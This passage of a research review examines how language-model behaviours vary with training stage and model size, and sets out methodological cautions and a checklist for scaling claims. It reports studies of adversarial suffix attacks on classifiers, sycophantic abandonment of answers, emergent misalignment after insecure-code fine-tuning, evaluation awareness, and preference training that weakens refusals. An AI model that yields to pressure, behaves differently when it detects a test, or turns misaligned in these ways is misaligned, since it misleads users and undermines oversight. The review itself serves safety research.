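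The match between models' predictions of ordinary text and simple word statistics also rises and falls during training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Early in training, the predictions follow how common each word is. They then come to resemble the statistics of word pairs, then of three-word sequences and so on, and the match with each shorter pattern weakens as training continues. They tested over 1,400 checkpoints of base models, including ten Pythia sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens, and models with two other architectures. The order was the same in all of them and barely differed between seeds. Larger models moved further from the short patterns, which fits the idea that small models have to rely on them more.

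The ability to predict human reading shows a clearer peak. People take longer to read words that are harder to predict, so researchers test whether a model's word probabilities improve a statistical prediction of reading times. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that this improvement peaks at about 2 billion tokens for all Pythia sizes, less than 1% of the way through training, and then shrinks even as the models get better at predicting text. Comparing final checkpoints therefore mainly shows how far each size has declined. Earlier work found that larger models predict reading times less well, but it mostly compared final checkpoints.

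Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the peak coincides with the sudden appearance of specialized attention heads, including some that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. To check this, they trained small models from scratch with different batch sizes. The peaks came at widely different token counts but close to the appearance of these heads in three of four sets of reading data. Switching off single heads gave mixed results. Discouraging the heads from forming during training reduced the later decline, which is better evidence that they help cause it.

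A study that uses only later checkpoints can miss changes that happen early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of all five PolyPythias sizes learned to match pronouns to a person's gender between about step 100 and step 1,000. Around the same time, the models suddenly developed a strong preference for male words. Michaelov and Bergen's earliest checkpoint was from step 2,000, which would be too late to see either change.

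Different models also learn skills in a fairly similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in nine base models, including three Pythia sizes trained on equal numbers of tokens and three OLMo 2 sizes. It recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. Models learned copying first, and multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning late. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. The agreement disappeared when success was measured relative to each model's own best score. Small models could therefore help predict which skills a larger one will learn first, but not the exact step at which it will learn them.

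Behaviour can still be erratic when a prompt makes a wrong answer tempting. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints from before mid-training of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. In one test, the answers to the worked examples are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model has to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The larger model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. In another test, the worked examples are obviously true or false, and the questions are surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance on this test also jumped back and forth, so the ability to tell truth from plausibility did not improve steadily.

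Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, and a single further training step changed almost nothing, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. The larger model used the general solution more often, but the two sizes did not train on identical text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

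Choosing a different checkpoint also changed how models responded to fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer. A comparison of two sizes at one checkpoint each could therefore make either size look more misaligned. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints at each size and reporting the spread would reduce this risk.

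### Robustness to adversarial input

An adversarial input is text that an attacker has altered to make a model fail. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on such inputs. All ten had been pretrained on the same number of tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned each model as a classifier on 20,000 examples per task. The six tasks included spotting spam, judging film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two replies. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are not a controlled suite because their training data is not public.

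Even the smallest Pythia model can learn most of these tasks, so models can be compared across three orders of magnitude in size. The attacks add a short string, chosen at random or by an automated search, to the input. The success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack.

Without adversarial training, larger models were often more robust, but not always. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against the 6.9-billion-parameter model than against one about a fiftieth of its size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, and the differences between sizes were smaller.

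Some of the apparent benefit of size could come from guessing. On the task about harmful replies, accuracy before the attack was about 59% for the smallest Pythia model and 69% for the largest. If both labels are equally common and a model either has learned the answer or guesses, about two-thirds of the smallest model's correct answers are guesses, compared with a little under half of the largest model's. Guesses are probably easier to overturn, so the larger model would look more robust even if its learned answers were no harder to overturn.

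Training every model on the same number of tokens may also contribute to the large models' advantage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that overtraining makes models harder to fine-tune, based on checkpoints of OLMo 1B, OLMo 2 7B and another 7-billion-parameter model at different points in their training. The smallest Pythia models have by far the most tokens per parameter, so they may be harder to fine-tune for the same reason.

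Adversarial training fine-tunes a model on inputs that have already fooled it, with the correct labels. Howe and colleagues repeated this in rounds, generating new attacks against the current model each time. On several tasks, the attack's success rate dropped from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing in total because each round required more. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

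Larger models were also more robust than smaller ones when the attacker placed the string near the end of the input instead of at the very end. No model of any size was robust when the string came at the beginning.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more compute, at every model size and both with and without adversarial training. This trend was much smoother than the trend with model size. Larger Pythia models took more attack steps to break, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps.

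Howe and colleagues compared sizes by expressing the attacker's compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. In Pythia, pretraining compute and the compute needed for one attack step both grow roughly in proportion to parameters, so equal fractions mean about the same number of attack steps at every size. In a proportional suite, pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the same fraction would allow more steps against a larger model. The extra steps alone could make larger models look easier to break.

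The researchers also asked how much more an attacker must spend when the defender doubles the computing for adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the answer depends on the slope m of the line that keeps the success rate constant:

increase in attack computing = 2^m

When the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its compute if m = 1, but needs only 41% more at a hypothetical m = 0.5. For every Pythia size on the spam task, m was below 1, so the attacker gained an advantage when both sides doubled their compute. But the whole line shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, because adversarial training with a given amount of compute made larger models relatively more compute-intensive to attack.

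The findings apply most directly to classifiers such as spam or content filters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) later tested post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on harmful requests. It similarly found that size alone did not consistently improve robustness, while more compute predictably helped the attacker.

### Sycophancy

Studies of sycophancy now cover many checkpoints but still provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints of 30 models from ten families, from early pretraining to the released versions. They gave each model a short moral story, a verdict written in as the model's own answer, and a user's reply. The score is how much more often the model abandons the verdict when the user disagrees than when the user makes a neutral remark.

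In most of the models, the behaviour was present before post-training. It usually rose at a point tied to the training data:

| Model | Before the rise | After the rise | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 24 points | 59 points | Mid-training with instruction data began |
| Apertus 8B | 10 points | 27 points | Supervised fine-tuning |

K2-Horizon, a third model with 3.7 billion parameters, already gave way at its first saved checkpoint. Post-training then raised or lowered the score by a median of 11 points. The 30 models differ in token budget, data and post-training, so Huang and Cai say they cannot isolate the effect of size.

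If instruction data can more than double a sycophancy score within 2,000 steps, as in the Olmo 3 result, a comparison of finished base models from a suite with a mid-training stage may mostly reflect how much of that data each size received.

The measure affects the conclusion here too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 checkpoints from four base models and their post-trained versions, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. According to Huang and Cai's summary, base models seldom gave up their own correct answers when simply asked a question such as "Are you sure?", but post-trained models did. Huang and Cai instead wrote the first answer themselves and counted every change, whether that answer was right or wrong. A base model may abandon an answer it was given more easily than one it reached itself. Comparing sizes therefore requires the same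 kind of first answer for every model, and small models may know too few correct answers for a test that counts only those.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also follows sycophancy through training, in Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. It tests only one size per family, so it can compare training stages but can't show an effect of size.

### Bias, toxicity and harmful requests

Recent work on bias likewise compares training stages at a single size. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested four stages of Olmo 3 7B and found that the share of biased results rose from 17.8% in the pretrained model to about 36% after supervised fine-tuning and about 52% at the end of post-training. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examined hiring decisions at four stages of one Olmo model. It also identified supervised fine-tuning as the main source of added bias, but warned against inferring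 much from a single model. If later stages add this much bias, a size trend in Pythia's base models could easily disappear or reverse after post-training.

Biderman and colleagues' pronoun experiment remains the main test of bias on altered data at several sizes. It used four fixed-token base models.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) retrained OLMo 1B with different shares of text from 4chan, a forum known for toxic posts, up to 25% of the corpus. With the 4chan text, more of the model's attention heads specialized in detecting toxicity. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether a larger model would respond more strongly. Older evidence on how size affects toxicity is weak and inconsistent. McKenzie and colleagues cite a finding that the largest GPT-3 models wrote the most toxic text, but Chinchilla and Gopher scored about the same on toxicity despite their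 very different sizes.

Compliance with harmful requests is hard to study in Pythia because base models haven't learned to refuse. Howe and colleagues tested it only in post-trained Qwen2.5 models. They found larger models harder to attack and attribute this to safety training. Before the attack, the smallest model refused 56% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98%, so the models differed in how well they had learned to refuse as well as in how well they withstood attacks.

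Computing is not the main obstacle for tests that work on base models. Michaelov and Bergen ran all twelve tasks on 64 Pythia checkpoints in just under 42 hours on one GPU. A sycophancy or bias test on the same checkpoints would probably take about as much computing. Adding the ten seeds available at the smaller sizes would show how much of any trend is due to chance.

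## Extending a trend to larger and post-trained models

Most of the size trends described so far come from base models with at most 13 billion parameters. Using them to predict how a large assistant will behave assumes that they hold at larger sizes and after post-training, which the suites leave out.

### Behaviours that Pythia is too weak to show

Pythia's largest model is near chance on MMLU, and no model in the suite can read more than 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words of English. A single web page or error log can fill that space. Planning over many steps, using tools and recognizing a safety test all need more ability or more text, so a study can't measure them at any Pythia size. All eight models would probably score near zero on such tests. This flat trend wouldn't show whether the behaviour grows with size, because none of the models could have shown the behaviour.

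Olmicro narrows this gap. Its models can read up to 64,000 tokens, and PyTorchKR reports that the largest one, after experimental post-training, solved 35% of the problems on AIME 2026, a difficult maths competition for school students. That model is probably capable enough for studying whether models take shortcuts when training rewards only the final answer, but the suite has no models larger than 2.7 billion parameters.

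Larger open models are likely to follow. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software that Ai2 built for mixture-of-experts models in the trillion-parameter range. A model of that size would have the missing abilities, but a suite would also need smaller models trained with the same recipe.

### Extending a line to a trillion parameters

Suppose that a researcher measures some behaviour at Pythia's eight sizes, plots the scores against the logarithm of the parameter count and fits a straight line. The line can then be extended to a model with a trillion parameters, about 83 times as many as Pythia's largest. The standard error of a new observation at that size is

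σ × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here σ is the residual spread (the typical distance of the scores from the line), n is the number of sizes, x is log₁₀ of the parameter count, x̄ is the average of x over the suite, and x₀ is the value of x for the new model. For Pythia, x̄ is 9.02 (about 1 billion parameters) and the sum in the denominator is 4.20. The result is 1.2σ at 12 billion parameters and 1.8σ at a trillion.

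That is a surprisingly small increase for such a long extrapolation. The formula assumes that the true relationship is a straight line at every size, so it accounts only for noise in the scores and uncertainty about the line's slope and height, not for a possible bend.

An invented example illustrates how much a bend in the trend can matter. Suppose the fitted line rises by 6 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with a residual spread of 2 points. The second column of the table below follows that line, and the third follows a slightly curved relationship that would give the same fitted line across the eight Pythia sizes.

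| Parameters | Straight line | Slight curve | 95% interval around the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 33.1 | 32.0 | 27.2 to 39.0 |
| 1 billion | 40.0 | 40.8 | 34.8 to 45.2 |
| 12 billion | 46.5 | 45.4 | 40.7 to 52.2 |
| 120 billion | 52.5 | 46.6 | 45.3 to 59.6 |
| 1 trillion | 58.0 | 45.0 | 49.2 to 66.8 |

Within Pythia's range, the curve is never much more than 1 point from the line, and its bend is about as large as the standard error of an estimate from eight models, so these data could not be used to distinguish the two. At a trillion parameters they differ by 13 points, and the curve is outside the line's 95% interval. The curve also peaks at about 90 billion parameters and then falls, while the line keeps rising. Some real behaviours also change direction with scale, as the U-shaped results on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks showed.

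The extended trend also assumes far less training text than a developer would use. Every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the trend predicts the behaviour of a trillion-parameter model trained on 0.3 tokens per parameter. A developer who followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would use 20 trillion tokens, about six doublings more. In the notation used earlier, the forecast would then need a correction of 6t, and a suite's final checkpoints can't be used to estimate t. If each doubling of the training text lowered the score by 1 point, the forecast would be 6 points too high.

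Errors at the small end of the suite also affect the forecast. In this fit, the 70-million-parameter model has almost as much influence on the trillion-parameter prediction as the 12-billion one. If the shared recipe suits the smallest model badly and its score is 5 points too low, the forecast comes out about 3.5 points too high. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are harder to tune. They trained models with hundreds of random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

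### How far forecasts have held

Olmicro's forecast is the best published example from a controlled suite, but it covered a much shorter distance. Ai2 predicted the fifth model's average capability score to within 0.3 points, and that model is only about twice the size of the fourth. A trillion parameters is more than six doublings beyond Pythia's largest model. The Olmicro line can't continue that far because, at almost 9 points per doubling, it would reach the maximum score of 100 at about 80 billion parameters and predict about 132 at a trillion.

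Some longer forecasts have worked. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a 2025 analysis of how test scores change with scale, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of coding problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also noted that individual problems did not always get easier with scale, even though the average improved smoothly. A safety test that depends on one scenario resembles a single problem more than the average. A forecast from Pythia to a trillion-parameter model would also cover a larger gap, since training that model at 20 tokens per parameter takes more than 5,000 times the compute of Pythia's largest model.

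Even loss, which changes more smoothly than any behaviour, is hard to extrapolate far. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss formulas to carefully tuned models with 4 to 34 million parameters and accurately predicted the loss at 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit. When they repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the predictions agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes. At large sizes, the prediction depends mostly on the constant E, the loss that remains for a perfect model, which is hard to estimate from small models. A typical behavioural trend is fitted to less data, with only one run per size.

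More flexible formulas have not made task scores reliably predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists attempts to predict these scores using curved formulas, compute or pretraining loss, and still describes reliable prediction as a challenge. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

### Two trends that did not carry over

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is one behaviour that Pythia can't show. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 instruction-tuned models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, and concludes that awareness grows with size according to a power law. The study left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous.

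Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes per family and included Qwen. Manek used a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates test prompts from deployment prompts. A probe score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

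| Model | Probe score | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Both measures fall with size in Gemma 2, and neither rises steadily in Qwen 2.5. The test has only 400 items, so a gap of less than about 7 points between two accuracies could be due to chance, and the three largest Qwen models are too close to tell apart when asked. Manek suggests that the earlier study missed such patterns because it usually had only one or two sizes per family. That can't be the whole explanation, because it included five sizes of Gemma 3, although those sizes differ in more than parameter count, as described at the start.

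The probe worked best near the last layer in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models but within the first few layers in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. A researcher who probed every model at the same relative depth could have found a strong trend caused only by the choice of layer.

A finding of no effect in small models may also fail to hold in larger ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that fine-tuning on insecure code caused in some Olmo 3 checkpoints. It compared a copy of each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion), were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs. Someone who had stopped at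 Pythia's sizes would have concluded that the effect was weak or absent.

The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, but the models come from four families and differ in many ways besides size. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more. This matters for controlled suites because base models have had little alignment training, so they have little alignment to lose. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 was significantly worse in only one of its two runs.

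### What post-training adds to the question

Many safety questions have no clear meaning for a base model. For example, asking whether larger models refuse more harmful requests assumes they were trained to refuse. A base model may still fail to help, perhaps by continuing the request with more questions, and a scorer could count that as safe. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), a safety test in several languages, found base models largely unsafe, with some differing by more than 10%. Safety did not clearly improve with size, and the trend was even less clear in instruction-tuned models.

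The score after post-training can be written as

P(N) = B(N) + Δ(N)

where B(N) is the base model's score at size N and Δ(N) is the change that post-training produces. The size trend in P is the trend in B plus the trend in Δ, and a suite of base models gives only the first. If post-training changes larger models more, the final trend can be steeper, flat or reversed. In the planted-preference experiment of Graf and colleagues, for example, B was almost flat at the highest poison rate but the preference that survived instruction tuning shrank with size.

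Measuring Δ at every size requires either post-training the suite or using models that a developer has already post-trained in stages.

### Post-training every size with one recipe

Training each model with the same examples, learning rate and number of steps keeps the design controlled and is practical for small suites, but the strength of the same recipe varies with model size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, and misalignment appeared only after that. A fixed number of steps may therefore overtrain a model that learns quickly and be barely enough for a slower one.

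A recipe tuned at one size can also fail at others. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a base model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a context marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice inside that context and tested it outside. In a model with 120 billion parameters, the share of misaligned answers on questions unlike the training data fell from 41% to 17%. The benefit did not carry over robustly to models in the same family with 30 and 550 billion parameters. The researchers attribute this to sensitivity to the training settings, so the technique might work at those sizes after retuning. A study that used one recipe at all three sizes would have found that the benefit peaks at the middle size.

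The choice of post-training method can also change the trend. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the standard method of training models on pairs of better and worse answers with one that presents the pairs in stages. The staged method's safety advantage grew with model size across three sizes of Qwen3. Two researchers who each used one of these methods at every size would therefore report different trends for the same models.

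Developers rarely use one recipe unchanged across model sizes. In *OLMo 2 1B training lessons*, natolambert, one of the model's developers, recalls that the team thought it had to keep adjusting the 1-billion-parameter model in ways that suit small models but don't work on large ones. Instead of using an identical recipe, researchers can tune each size until it reaches the same target, such as refusing 95% of clearly harmful requests. This is closer to practice, but the models then differ in how much training they needed, so any behaviour that depends on the amount of training will also vary with size.

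Matching models on a target doesn't make them equivalent either. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested two copies of the 1-billion-parameter deduplicated Pythia model, both taken from the step 24,000 checkpoint, which had trained on about 50 billion tokens. One copy trained on 500 million more tokens of web text and the other on the same amount of safety text, so their pretraining differed only in the last 1%. After both learned from the same example answers, they closely matched in refusals, general ability and instruction following. The same preference training then weakened refusals in both copies, but less in the one that had trained on safety text.

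A small grid, as with token counts, is a reasonable compromise. A researcher could post-train each model size with the same recipe at two or three training lengths, test the behaviour after every stage, and report whether the size trend keeps its sign. These runs are short compared with pretraining, so they need only modest extra compute.

### Using OLMo's released stages

With the staged OLMo models, researchers don't have to do the training themselves and can study recipes that a developer used, but they can't control those recipes. All four OLMo 2 sizes went through the stages in the same basic order. Ai2 post-trained the 32-billion-parameter model with version 3.1 of its Tülu recipe, so comparing sizes requires checking which version each of the others received.

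Comparing across families is harder because the training stages come in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 7B from training on example answers to preference tuning to reinforcement learning, but in Apertus 1.5 8B reinforcement learning comes before preference tuning. A checkpoint taken after preference tuning has therefore already been through reinforcement learning in Apertus but not in OLMo.

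These models are more useful for finding out why a behaviour changes than for measuring how the change varies with size. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the interpretability company Goodfire used Olmo's open preference data to investigate why preference training had made a model more willing to answer harmful requests framed as fiction or hypothetical scenarios, even as it improved the model's general abilities. Goodfire traced part of the loss of refusals to individual training pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one discouraged the request. It then tested targeted changes to the data. If the same pairs also reduced refusals in a model of another size, that would be good evidence for a common cause, even if the reduction were larger or smaller.

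### What a base-model trend is still good for

Despite these gaps, base-model suites are useful for safety because they can identify mechanisms, and a mechanism may carry over to larger models even when the slope of a trend does not. Experiments with planted text show that larger models need fewer copies to memorize a passage, and experiments with altered pronouns show that training text changes gender bias. Researchers can test for these specific effects in a large assistant with far fewer runs than they would need to discover them there. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the benefit of adding good examples of AI behaviour persisted after post-training, so a cause in the pretraining data can matter in the finished model.

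A mechanism still needs to be checked at a larger size, especially when it involves the data. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models of different sizes trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, which no longer holds when the data changes. They conclude that small experiments are useful for improving models on fixed data but have limited power to predict the results of data changes at large scale. This limit applies to most safety interventions in pretraining, because they change the data.

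A controlled result of "no trend" is also informative if the test could have detected one. With Pythia's eight sizes and a residual spread of 2 points, the 95% interval for the slope is about ±2.4 points per tenfold increase in parameters. A flat result would therefore rule out a linear change of more than about 5 points between the smallest and largest models. If a comparison of commercial assistants had suggested a 20-point rise over a similar range, size alone would be an unlikely explanation, and the next step would be to examine their data and post-training. The flat result would not rule out an effect that appears only at much larger sizes, such as 200 billion parameters.

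### A checklist for claims that a behaviour grows with scale

Anyone reporting such a claim should be able to answer these questions, and readers can use them to judge the claim. The questions are meant for a suite that has already passed the audit described for Pythia.

1. What does "scale" mean? Give the parameter count of each model, with or without embeddings, and its training tokens. State whether the trend is for a fixed token count, a fixed ratio or something in between.
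2. Could the smallest model do the task? Report accuracy beside the behavioural score, and the share of answers that the scorer could not classify. In Manek's test, one small Llama model gave usable answers to only 60% of the items.
3. What does a control show at each size? For memorization the control is unseen text, for poison it is a clean twin, and for fine-tuning it is a copy trained on harmless examples.
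4. How much do repeated runs differ? If there is one run per size, say so and use the spread from a similar suite.
5. Does the trend survive a second reasonable measure, prompt or checkpoint? Asking Manek's models directly gave a different pattern across the Qwen sizes from probing them.
6. Does a curve fit as well as a line? Publish the interval for the bend as well as the slope, and test the fit by leaving out the largest model and predicting it.
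7. How far beyond the data does the claim reach? Express the distance as a multiple of the largest size tested. Beyond about ten times, treat the forecast as a guess that needs a direct test.
8. Which stage of training do the models come from? For post-trained models, state whether every size had the same recipe, who tuned it and at which size, and whether a longer or shorter version changes the trend.
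9. Has anyone seen the trend in another family? Agreement makes a shared flaw less likely. Disagreement means that size is at most part of the cause.
10. Does the wording stay within the evidence? For the invented example above, a defensible version would be: "In Pythia base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, the score rose by 6 ± 2.4 points per tenfold increase in parameters." The words "larger models are more dangerous" would need evidence on larger, post-trained models.
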